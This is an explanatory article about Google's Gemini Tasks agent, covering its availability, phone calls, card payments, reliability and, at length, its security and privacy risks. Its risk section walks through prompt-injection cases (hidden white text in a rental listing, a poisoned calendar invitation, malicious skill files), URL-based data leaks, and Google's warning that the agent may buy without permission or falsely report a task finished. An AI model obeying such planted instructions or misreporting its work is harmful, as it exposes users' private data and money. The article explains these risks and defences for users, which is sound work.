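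Free access is now available in the United States, Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. In June, Google excluded all of these countries except the United States. Australians had no access in June, paid access in July and free access in November. Those who subscribed to Pro only for Spark may no longer need the subscription.

The free version uses the Gemini 4 Hydrogen model. Google says it is for "hundreds of millions of people" in its announcement, quoted in らぼまる's *Google、Gemini 4 Hydrogenを無料展開 複雑タスク対応* (2026). Rijo puts the Gemini app's audience at more than 1 billion people a month, so most of those people either live outside the six countries or aren't considered likely to use the free version.

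Europe is the largest gap in the agent's availability. In August Google still excluded the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, even for subscribers, and none of them is among the six countries that now have free access. Outside those six, Google says only that Pro and Ultra subscribers can use Tasks in "select countries". The exclusions probably still apply, since Google would likely have announced a European launch in November. Anyone in Europe who wants the agent can check Google's list of countries before paying for a subscription.

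### What subscribers still get

In the six countries, the clearest benefit of a subscription is the higher usage limit. Someone who wants a weekly email summary can reasonably start with the free version, while someone who runs several schedules every hour is more likely to need a subscription.

Pro and Ultra subscribers can also use Gemini 4 Argon in the app, though Google hasn't confirmed that the agent uses it. Outside the six countries, users need a subscription to use Tasks, if Google offers it there.

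Phone calls, card payments and the other additions don't seem to require a subscription. Google called them "advanced features" but didn't list them in one place, so Rijo compiled a list from the announcement's footnotes and instructions. The conditions in that list concern the user's location and phone number. Steele also describes calls and purchases as part of the update that made Tasks free.

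The effect of cancelling a subscription probably depends on the country. In August, when everyone had to pay, Google said that people who cancelled would lose the agent. Their current tasks would finish, and their schedules would pause until they subscribed again. Subscribers in the six countries should now drop to the free allowance instead, but the old rule probably still applies elsewhere. Subscribers outside the six countries who rely on a schedule, such as a rent reminder, may need a replacement before they cancel.

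### A phone call to a business

Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, used the agent after a warning light came on in the family's minivan, a 2019 Honda Odyssey. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Woodward asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early service appointment for Friday. The call went roughly like this:

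1. Gemini found the dealerships on Google Maps.
2. It phoned both at the same time and waited through the hold music.
3. It told the dealerships straight away that it was an AI.
4. It agreed a time that suited Woodward's calendar.
5. It added the appointment to the calendar.

The whole job took less than five minutes. The agent should also ask for approval before it dials, because Google designed it to ask before sending communications on the user's behalf. That is the best time to check the number and the instructions, since a dealership may have separate lines for sales and service, and the user may not have time to correct a mistake once the call has started.

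In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that could book a haircut or a restaurant table by phone, talking to the person who answered. The calls in Tasks very probably build on Duplex. By July 2026 Google Search could also phone local shops in the United States. In Google's example, a person looking for a toy nearby answers a few questions about it, Google calls shops to ask about stock and discounts, and the person gets a summary by text or email.

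The Search feature only collects information, so a mistake might lead to a wasted trip, but a call from Tasks can commit the user to something. If Gemini mishears "the thirteenth" as "the thirtieth", the user may miss an appointment and have to pay for it. The calendar entry comes from the same conversation, so it would repeat the error. If the task thread includes a transcript of the call, the user can compare it with the calendar entry. Otherwise, the best check is a confirmation from the dealership by text or email.

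A precise request also helps. For the minivan, the user could write, "Book a diagnostic appointment on Friday before 9 a.m. Accept a fee of up to $150, but don't agree to any repairs." Without the last instruction, Gemini would have to guess whether the user wanted any extra work a service adviser might offer. If Gemini phones two businesses at once and both offer a suitable time, it needs to accept one and clearly decline the other, or the second may hold a slot that the user won't use.

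Businesses can opt out of these calls at any time, and the user then has to phone them directly. Calling is also "not currently available in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, and Nebraska", according to the footnote that Rijo quotes. It is unclear whether this refers to the user's location, the business's, or both, so someone in Omaha, Nebraska, may have to try the feature to find out whether it can call a garage across the river in Iowa.

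### A purchase

Woodward also had the agent buy a USB-C charger. Gemini compared several, asked what wattage and colour Woodward wanted, and found a discount code worth $10. It then paid through Google Pay.

In August the agent might have stopped at checkout and asked the user to type in the card details. It can now pay with a card token, a substitute number that the card company links to the real one. The shop never receives the real number, so thieves can't steal it from the shop's records. Google worked with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on the tokens, which work only with supported cards. Users keep their usual points, cashback and purchase protection.

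Card companies can also put limits on a token. According to the cryptocurrency data site CoinGecko, Mastercard gives each agent its own token, which the cardholder can restrict to groceries, for example, or to a monthly amount. The cardholder agrees to those limits at the start and doesn't have to approve every payment. Google is stricter. Steele reports that Gemini's agent needs a person's approval before it gives out payment details or private account information.

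#### The Agent Payments Protocol

Online shops usually assume that a person presses the "buy" button. When an agent presses it, the shop and the bank need other evidence that the customer wanted the item. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol to provide this evidence, and more than 60 companies supported it at launch, including PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

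The evidence consists of digitally signed records called mandates. When the user is present, an intent mandate records what they asked for, and a cart mandate records their approval of the final basket. Another mandate covers the payment. The signatures make tampering detectable because if a seller changed a price in the cart mandate after the user approved it, the signature would no longer match.

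#### A charger with a $40 cap

Users can set a hard spending cap before the agent starts shopping. Suppose someone writes, "Buy a black 65-watt USB-C charger. Spend no more than $40, including tax and delivery." The agent finds two suitable chargers and a code that takes $10 off the first. Sales tax is 8 per cent of the item's price.

| | Charger A | Charger A with the code | Charger B |
|---|---|---|---|
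| Price | $34.99 | $24.99 | $36.00 |
| Delivery | $5.99 | $5.99 | Free |
| Sales tax | $2.80 | $2.00 | $2.88 |
| Total | $43.78 | $32.98 | $38.88 |
| Within the cap | No | Yes | Yes |

Charger A looks cheaper than charger B, but without the code, delivery and tax take it over the cap, so the request should mention delivery and tax. Google describes the cap as a limit on spending, and a user could easily think of the total while the agent looks at the listed price.

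The agent proposes charger A with the code, for $32.98, and the user approves. If the shop then rejects the code, the total rises to $43.78 and the cap should stop the purchase. A $50 cap would not stop it. In that case the approved basket would protect the user better, because the cart mandate records a total of $32.98 and the agent should need a new approval for anything else.

A spending cap doesn't stop the agent from picking the wrong product. A 20-watt charger for $15 is well under the cap but would charge a laptop slowly or not at all. The user has to notice the mistake in the approval request.

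If they don't, the protocol may be of little use. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that the records can show what information each party received, which helps establish the facts in a dispute. But showing that an agent bought something the user hadn't approved doesn't decide who should pay for it. If the user approved the 20-watt charger by mistake, the records would support the shop, and the user would probably depend on the shop's returns policy, as with any other online order.

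#### Receipts in Google Wallet

After the purchase, the receipt and delivery tracking go to Google Wallet, the company's app for cards, tickets and passes. Google released Wallet for iPhones in the United States on the same day as the Tasks update, though iPhone users can't tap to pay with it in shops.

Wallet also has a new "Agents" page that lists what the user has bought through Gemini. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, found it on the Wallet website on 19 November. Google was gradually releasing it there and on iPhones. The page had not yet reached Android, so Android users had to open the website. It should be particularly useful for people who let the agent shop regularly, since a forgotten weekly order is easier to spot in a list of purchases than among dozens of task threads.

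Google also sends email and phone notifications as the agent places an order. Google Pay offers instalments for some purchases in Gemini, so users should check the payment method as well as the total before approving.

Google's announcement doesn't list the countries where the agent can pay. The Agents page is for users in the United States, and Rijo counts payments among the features that start there, so they probably aren't available yet in the other five countries.

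### Requests by text message and email

Users in the United States can give the agent a task without opening the Gemini app:

| | Text message | Email |
|---|---|---|
| How to send a request | Text Gemini from a phone | Forward an email to gemini@google.com |
| What it requires | A US number with an eligible mobile carrier | No condition stated, apart from the US release |
| Setting it up | Settings > Channels > Text with Gemini > Set up, then verify the number | No separate set-up described |

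The text messages use RCS, a newer standard than SMS. Some carriers don't qualify, so a US number isn't always enough. Texting suits short requests sent while the user is out, such as "Ask the garage if my car is ready". The agent still needs the same approvals.

Forwarding is more convenient when an email already contains the details of the job. A parent who gets a message from the dentist about a child's check-up on Tuesday could forward it with the line "Move this to a morning next week", without copying out the dentist's name, the phone number or the old appointment. Google's help index also lists a page about assigning and tracking tasks through email, which suggests that users can follow the agent's progress from their inbox.

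An email chain may contain more than the agent needs. If the dentist's message is above a long exchange about an unpaid bill, the parent should delete the exchange before forwarding the message.

People in Tokyo or Toronto can use the free agent in the app but will have to wait for these shortcuts.

### Whether the errands succeed

There is very little independent evidence on how reliable the agent is. Three days after the launch, Schwartz (2026) wrote about testing Tasks in *Forget asking Gemini how to do something*, for the technology site TechRadar, and suggested five everyday jobs for it. A reviewer's trial can show what the agent is like to use, but measuring a failure rate takes many repeated attempts, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement by early December.

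Google's best-known evidence is three of Woodward's own errands, involving the minivan, the charger and an electricity bill. All three succeeded, but an agent that failed half the time would still complete all three one time in eight. Woodward also chose which errands to write about and had no reason to include a failure.

Some errands are also easier to check than others. Woodward will know whether the dealership has the appointment and whether the charger arrives, but Gemini's explanation for a surprise $389 charge on the electricity bill is harder to verify. Gemini looked through past statements and attributed the charge to the heat pump, which was switching on at about 4 p.m., when electricity cost more. This is plausible, but a cold month or a price rise could also increase a bill. The household could test the explanation by running the heat pump at cheaper times and comparing the next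 bill, allowing for the weather.

Google says the agent sometimes leaves the last click to the user, as in the hotel example. A shopper who misses this may not realize that the charger is still in the basket, so they can check for an order number or a receipt in Wallet.

A fair trial would count unfinished errands like this separately from failures. In a hypothetical trial of 50 restaurant bookings, the agent might complete 35, hand back 10 at the last step and get 5 wrong. The tester could report a success rate of 70 or 90 per cent, depending on whether the unfinished bookings count as successes. The 5 wrong bookings matter most to users, since a table on the wrong evening is worse than no table.

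The results would also depend on which businesses the tester chose. An agent can follow every instruction and still fail because a restaurant has opted out of AI calls or a shop's website blocks it. Trials of the same model in November and in spring might give different results if more businesses had started to refuse agents in between.

### Rival agents

OpenAI and Anthropic, like Google, first offered their agents to paying customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and fill in forms, to subscribers in July 2025. Anthropic opened its Chrome extension, which lets Claude work in the user's browser, to all paying subscribers that December.

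ChatGPT can also now pay by card. CoinGecko describes a connection with Visa in which the token has a spending limit and a list of approved shops. In the early version, the user gets a notification to approve each purchase. Google also has a spending cap and an approval step, but the reports of its launch don't mention a list of approved shops. Such a list would prevent some bad purchases that a cap allows, like a cheap charger from an unknown seller, but it would also stop the agent from getting a better price at a shop the user hadn't thought of.

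Google's main advantage is that many people already keep the information its agent needs in Google services. In the minivan example, the agent used Maps to find the dealerships and Calendar to choose a time, so Woodward didn't have to supply either. This matters less to someone who keeps their appointments in Microsoft Outlook and their receipts on paper.

Meta's assistant, Muse, can shop online too, but Steele notes that Amazon has blocked it from buying on its site.

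## Mistakes, hidden instructions and private data

Google's agent can harm its user by making a mistake, by following instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page or email, or by giving private information to a website that doesn't need it. Google has built safeguards against these risks but says they don't guarantee protection, and it asks users to supervise the agent.

### Three risks in one search for a flat

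Suppose someone asks the agent to pick three flats to rent and arrange viewings.

Even without an attacker, the agent might make a mistake, such as booking a viewing for the wrong Saturday. Google warns that in Chrome the agent can also click the wrong button, put the wrong number of items in a basket, buy something without permission, or report that a task is finished when it isn't. Google tells users they are responsible for the agent's actions, including unexpected purchases.

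One of the listings might contain white text on a white background. The person sees the photographs and the rent, but the agent also reads an instruction to send the person's documents to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the user's request and the page's text both reach the model as words, and a model can't always identify which instructions come from an untrusted source, as *BrowseSafe++* (2026) explains. Attackers can also use images, emails and documents. The website itself may be honest, since the instructions can be in a customer review or in content that the page loads from another site, as Parker (2025) notes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

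The letting agency's form might have an optional box for income, which the AI agent fills in because it has seen a payslip in Google Drive. Nobody has attacked the agent and it has completed the form correctly, but the person didn't want the agency to know their salary. Google says the agent can share names, contact details, files and preferences with websites, and can choose the websites itself.

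The risks can also combine. Hidden instructions are often meant to get private data, and a mistake such as attaching the wrong file can reveal it too.

### Why a task can do more harm than a Gem

A Gem mainly answered questions. If the flat hunter had pasted the listing into a Gem, the hidden text might have made Gemini recommend a damp flat, but they could have ignored the recommendation. Gems still carried some risk because they could use private files, but someone had to type each prompt and usually read the answer before anything else happened.

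A task can act on what it reads. It may have access to the user's mailbox while it visits websites run by strangers, and in the user's own Chrome it can use every site where they are signed in. Google warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, they may not be able to stop an unintended action.

The agent also reads far more than most people would paste into a Gem. An agent scheduled to read 40 emails a day reads 14,600 in a year. If one email in 5,000 contained hidden instructions (an invented rate), it would come across about three that year. Someone who used a Gem to polish the occasional letter might never come across one.

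In a paper on secure agents, Google acknowledges that the autonomy and power that make an agent useful also make it riskier. It adds that the model's own judgement isn't enough protection, because current models are still vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Confirmation

The agent needs the user's approval to send messages, change data, buy things or submit a web form. By October, Google also required approval for signing in to a website with a Google account. In Chrome, the agent also has to ask before it opens certain banking and medical sites. Parker explains that the browser checks sites against a fixed list, so a misled model can't skip asking.

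Confirmation helps against all three risks. The flat hunter can notice the wrong Saturday before the agent sends the request, refuse to email documents to an unknown address, or remove the salary from the form.

For most other actions, however, software has to recognise that the action is sensitive. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" and that Google is still improving how it handles borderline cases. There are also exceptions, such as bulk changes to private items in Google Tasks.

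A person can also approve something without understanding it. Before a browsing task, Google asks the user to review a plan and warns that Gemini will choose the sites and may share personal information with them. The flat hunter could approve the plan before anyone knows that a form includes a question about income. The agent should ask again before it submits the form, but by the ninth viewing request the flat hunter may not read every field before approving.

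Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying FAQ describe a setting for how often Gemini asks permission to act. The choices include "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". Google doesn't say in either one which actions the setting covers, but "Allow once" is safer for anything that affects money or other people.

Sources disagree on whether scheduled tasks need approval to send messages. *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI, says that scheduled personal tasks can send them without approval for each action. Google's list of actions that need confirmation includes sending communications and makes no exception for schedules. Google knows its own design best, but the agent may not always work as designed. Anyone who relies on it to ask first can test it by scheduling a harmless message to a friend.

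### Handing control to the user

For some steps, such as entering passwords or payment details, the agent stops and asks the user to take over the browser. In Chrome, the user may also have to accept terms of service or create an account personally. Google tells users to take control and enter passwords and card details on the web page, not in the task thread.

This mainly protects private data, because the password doesn't become part of the conversation with the model. Google Password Manager offers similar protection by signing the agent in without sharing the password with Gemini. In the password manager's settings, users can see and remove the sites they have allowed.

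Taking over to sign in protects the user's password, but the agent can still use the account afterwards. Once the flat hunter has signed in to a property site, for example, the agent can read their messages there and write new ones. A misled agent could also open a fake sign-in page and ask the user to take over, so it is safer to check the web address before typing anything.

In July, Coimbra and Dsilva said that the agent would hand payments back to the user. That is now only partly true because the agent can pay by card, so safety depends more on the approval, the spending cap and the card token.

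### Limits on sites and actions

Google says the agent restricts its browsing to the websites and actions that are relevant to the task. Parker describes how this works in Chrome:

1. A planning model reads the page and proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal.
3. If the critic approves, Chrome carries out the action.
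4. If it rejects the action, the planning model has to try something else. After repeated failures it can return control to the user.

The critic receives a description of the proposed action but not the raw content of the page. Hidden text in a property listing can therefore mislead the planning model without reaching the critic directly. If the planning model then proposes emailing the person's documents to a stranger, the critic should flag the action as unrelated to arranging a viewing.

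Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. For the flat hunter, a page of local school ratings might be only on the first list, while the letting agency's site would be on both. The flat hunter's online bank would be on neither, even if they were signed in. The software that approves new sites isn't exposed to untrusted web content either.

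Chrome also checks web addresses that the model writes itself and allows only known, public ones. Whoever runs a site can see the whole address that a visitor requests, so a misled agent could reveal the person's name and salary by adding them to the end of an address and opening the page.

These limits work best when an attack leads the agent away from its task, and less well when the harmful action looks like part of the task. For example, if hidden text on the letting agency's own site contains an instruction to put the person's income in the form, both the site and filling in the form are relevant to the task. The limits also do little about ordinary mistakes, such as booking a viewing for the wrong Saturday, because booking a viewing is still part of the task.

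In December 2025 Chrome had only a simpler version of the site limits, with no separate reading list. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published in August, says Chrome limits the agent to sites "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but doesn't say whether Google has added the reading list. It also says the critic vetoes an action "instantly" if an attack tries to hijack the agent. Parker sounds less certain, calling the critic one layer of defence and pointing out that it has less context than the planning model.

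Other software around the agent can also have flaws. According to Adversa AI, the vulnerability CVE-2026-0628 could let a compromised browser extension get past the isolation around Chrome's Gemini panel and reach the user's files and camera. Chrome updates itself automatically, which Parker says lets Google send out fixes quickly. Restarting the browser promptly when an update is waiting helps users get those fixes sooner.

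### Filters for suspicious content

Google also tries to spot hidden instructions before the agent acts on them. In Chrome, a classifier (a model trained to sort content into categories) checks every page the agent sees and can block actions that result from a suspected attack. Parker says it can't catch everything.

The Gemini app has its own filters for emails and other content. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* says the app may show a warning, leave out the suspicious part, or refuse to use any of the content. If one email in a batch contains an attack, for example, Gemini may not summarise any of them. Users who see a security warning shouldn't try to get round it by pasting the message into the chat.

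Some of these defences date from Gemini 2.5. Google said then that it trained the models on examples of attacks, reminded them to focus on the user's request, and removed suspicious web addresses from their answers. It hoped to force attackers to use methods that take more resources or are easier to detect.

### Refusing prohibited tasks

Google designed the agent to recognise and refuse certain harmful requests, including some that break Google's policy on prohibited uses of AI. This mostly protects other people from the user, but it may also stop a hidden instruction that asks for something obviously harmful.

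But many damaging instructions look ordinary. People forward emails and upload documents every day, and a request to do so is harmful only if the wrong person receives them. A refusal system can't detect that the flat hunter meant a different Saturday, and it may refuse a legitimate request, such as collecting examples of scam emails to warn an elderly relative.

### Deleting saved data

Google recommends deleting the cookies in the remote browser and the files on the remote computer after a sensitive session. Deleting the cookies signs the agent out of every site in that browser, so it has to ask before using those accounts again in a later task.

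Deletion also helps after some attacks. Google warns that hidden instructions could make the agent run a harmful command or install compromised software, which could then keep sending out data. The remote virtual machine should protect the user's own computer, but the agent's saved files would still be at risk. Clearing the virtual machine should remove both the software and those files.

Deleting these cookies can't recover information that someone else already has, such as a salary sent to a letting agency or a payslip copied by an attacker. It also leaves the cookies in the user's own Chrome, which has a separate control for them.

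Turning off the agent deletes the data in both the remote browser and the remote computer, but turning off the Keep Activity setting or deleting old chats does not.

### Google's advice on supervision

Google says its safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks" and calls active supervision the most important protection. In October it still described the agent as an experimental feature in early development.

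Users should be especially careful when a task is important, when the agent is signed in to a sensitive site, or when it uses connected apps such as Google Workspace. Google also advises against scheduling tasks that involve sensitive information or actions. If something goes wrong in Chrome, users can check the browser's history, which marks the pages the agent visited.

This advice is sensible, but the agent's main attraction is that nobody has to watch it. Few people will sit through a task they scheduled to run while they slept. A practical compromise is to schedule work that ends in a summary or a draft, and to start tasks that send, pay or delete only when there is time to watch. The flat hunter could have the agent list new flats every night, then request the viewings themselves in the morning.

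Drafts don't remove every risk, because the agent still reads the listings at night and hidden text in them could mislead it. But a user who limits the job in this way is more likely to be suspicious of an unexpected request for approval.

### Tests of prompt injection

Google tests its defences with automated systems that build malicious websites to mislead the agent in Chrome. Security researchers write the first attacks and AI models produce variations. Parker says that Google measures how often the attacks succeed and uses the results to check changes to Chrome, but doesn't publish a rate. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

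*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), a paper by independent researchers, tests whether an agent can be made to carry private information from one website to another. The agent gets an ordinary job on a page that contains invented private details, and another job on a page with hidden instructions. One AI model writes and keeps improving the instructions, while another judges whether the details reached the second page. An attack fails if the agent ignores the instructions, or notices and refuses them. The test resembles the flat hunter's situation, with a payslip open in one tab and a stranger's listing in another.

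*BrowseSafe++* focuses on detection and covers different kinds of web content and several languages. It also explains why success rates from such tests can mislead: a fixed set of attacks understates what an attacker can do. Suppose a filter stops 95 of 100 test attacks and the critic stops four of the remaining five, so that one succeeds. An attacker who finds that one can use it repeatedly, and the success rate is then much higher than 1 per cent.

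*PI-Hunter* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on finding the source of hidden instructions in simulated office and household jobs. The model found about a quarter of the sources on its own and more than four-fifths with the paper's method. These figures are for detecting attacks, so they don't show how many would have succeeded. The model is older than the one behind the free version of Tasks, and the test didn't include the app's confirmations or Chrome's limits on sites.

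Adversa AI reports a more direct test, in which independent researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation and got Google's agent to misuse its tools. The test shows that an attack through a connected app was possible, but not how often it would work or whether it still does. No attack success rate for Tasks itself seems to be public.

### Skills from other people

A skill is an easy place to hide harmful instructions because the user wants Gemini to follow it. Somebody might download a skill that formats a CV and not notice an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The critic in Chrome might be less helpful here because the user chose the skill, so its instructions may look like part of the user's goal.

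Researchers have found many unsafe skills in public collections, but their studies count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1 per cent of these skills had at least one vulnerability, and skills that came with programs were about twice as likely to have one. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, and the skill's author may have meant no harm.

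Malicious skills are rarer in the largest sample. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a study of 98,380 public skills in which researchers confirmed from the skills' behaviour that 157 (about one in 630) were malicious. Some stole passwords and other sign-in details, while others gave the agent hostile instructions. The true number may be higher, since collections tend to remove malicious skills once they are found.

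The danger can be much greater in some collections. *SKILLLITE* cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, a public marketplace, making up about a fifth of the skills there. In June 2026 the European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps.

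Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, but their results vary widely. *Context Matters* (2026) found that scanners marked 46.8 per cent of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23 per cent on Skills.sh and 6 per cent on SkillsDirectory. The paper points out that either many skills are malicious or the scanners raise many false alarms. Users therefore can't judge a skill only by whether it has a warning label.

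Popularity isn't a reliable guide either. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 listings from July and August, left out the most popular skills because they already get plenty of scrutiny, and unused ones because they can't harm anyone. Skills with a moderate number of users remain, and these may look established without anyone having checked them closely.

#### Whether this applies to Gemini

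None of these studies sampled skills that people share in the Gemini app, so their percentages don't apply there. Many of the skills in them were for programming agents, which may run on a developer's own computer with access to its files. According to Siddiqui, owners in Gemini share skills with named people, so a colleague's skill for writing minutes is probably safer than one from an anonymous publisher.

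The underlying danger does apply, because the Gemini app can import a skill.md file from anywhere. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found and reported malicious skills that people could install from three marketplaces at the time. It examined only the text of each skill's main file, which means that a skill can be dangerous even without a program attached. Google lists .md files among the places where attackers can hide instructions.

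A skill can also change after someone has checked it. 9to5Google's *Google now lets you share Gemini Gems* (2025) reported that when people shared Gems, the app displayed the notice "This Gem is shared. Instructions may change". People can let others edit their skills too, though it's unclear whether a recipient gets later changes automatically. Anyone who uses a shared skill for something important should reread it from time to time.

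Before using a skill from a stranger, it makes sense to read the whole file and look for outside addresses, commands to run, or instructions not to ask the user. The first test should use invented information, with Google Workspace disconnected. For a short skill, asking Gemini to write a new one is often easier than checking somebody else's.

The owner of a skill can also reveal private data by sharing it. Google's *Allow people to share skills externally* explains that someone who receives a Workspace Studio skill by link gets a copy with the owner's text, email addresses and links to Drive files. The link doesn't give access to the files, but their names and the email addresses may themselves be sensitive. Administrators can prevent employees from sharing these skills outside the organisation. In Gemini Enterprise, they can also require approval for shared skills, according to Google's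 *Manage skills*.

### What Google stores and who can see it

The rules depend mainly on whether the user has a personal or a Workspace account:

| | Personal account | Workspace account |
|---|---|---|
| How long Google keeps saved chats | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 months, or no automatic deletion | 18 months by default; administrators can choose 3 or 36 months |
| If the user or organisation turns off chat history | 72 hours | Up to 72 hours |
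| Use for training Google's AI models | Yes, if Keep Activity is on | Only with permission |
| Human review | Some chats | Only with permission |

On a personal account, Google saves chats, uploads and information from websites the user visits with Gemini. It uses this data to improve its services, including by training AI models. Human reviewers look at some chats to judge the answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a chat may still contain a name or address. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

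People can prevent most of this in ordinary chats by turning off Keep Activity. Google then doesn't train on their new chats unless they send feedback, though reviewers may still see some chats for safety reasons. But the agent's remote browser and remote computer, like most connected apps, work only when Keep Activity is on. People with personal accounts who want these features have to let Google use their activity to improve its models.

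This can include other people's information. Google's privacy notice covers data from connected apps, so if the agent reads a landlord's email, the contents can become part of the activity. Google asks people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but an agent may also find such information without the user entering it.

Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads. But basket and order data from shopping goes to Google Wallet, where Google can use it for personalisation and ads, depending on the user's settings.

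The rules for phone calls are less clear. In October Google described a Pixel calling feature that asks the user to approve the information it will share and doesn't give out card numbers, passwords or health information. Google stores the transcripts on its servers, but not the recordings, and uses neither to train its models. It published these rules before Tasks could make calls, so they may not cover calls made by Tasks.

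Workspace accounts have stronger protection. Google (2026) says in its privacy guide for organisations that, without permission, people don't review the accounts' content and Google doesn't use it to train generative AI models outside the organisation. Gemini can read only files and emails the employee already has permission to see. Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can also block an agent from sending certain kinds of data, such as financial records, just as they can an employee.

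Third-party apps have their own terms, and Google says Gemini in Chrome doesn't support compliance with HIPAA, the American law on health records. So a clinic that allows Gemini in its documents shouldn't assume staff can also use it in the browser with patients' records open. The guide dates from May and doesn't mention Spark or Tasks by name, so organisations should ask Google which terms apply before employees use the agent for confidential work.

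Google's promises cover only the copies Google holds, whichever account someone uses. A website or connected app that receives information from the agent handles it under its own policy. If the flat hunter wanted their salary removed from the letting agency's files, they would need to ask the agency.
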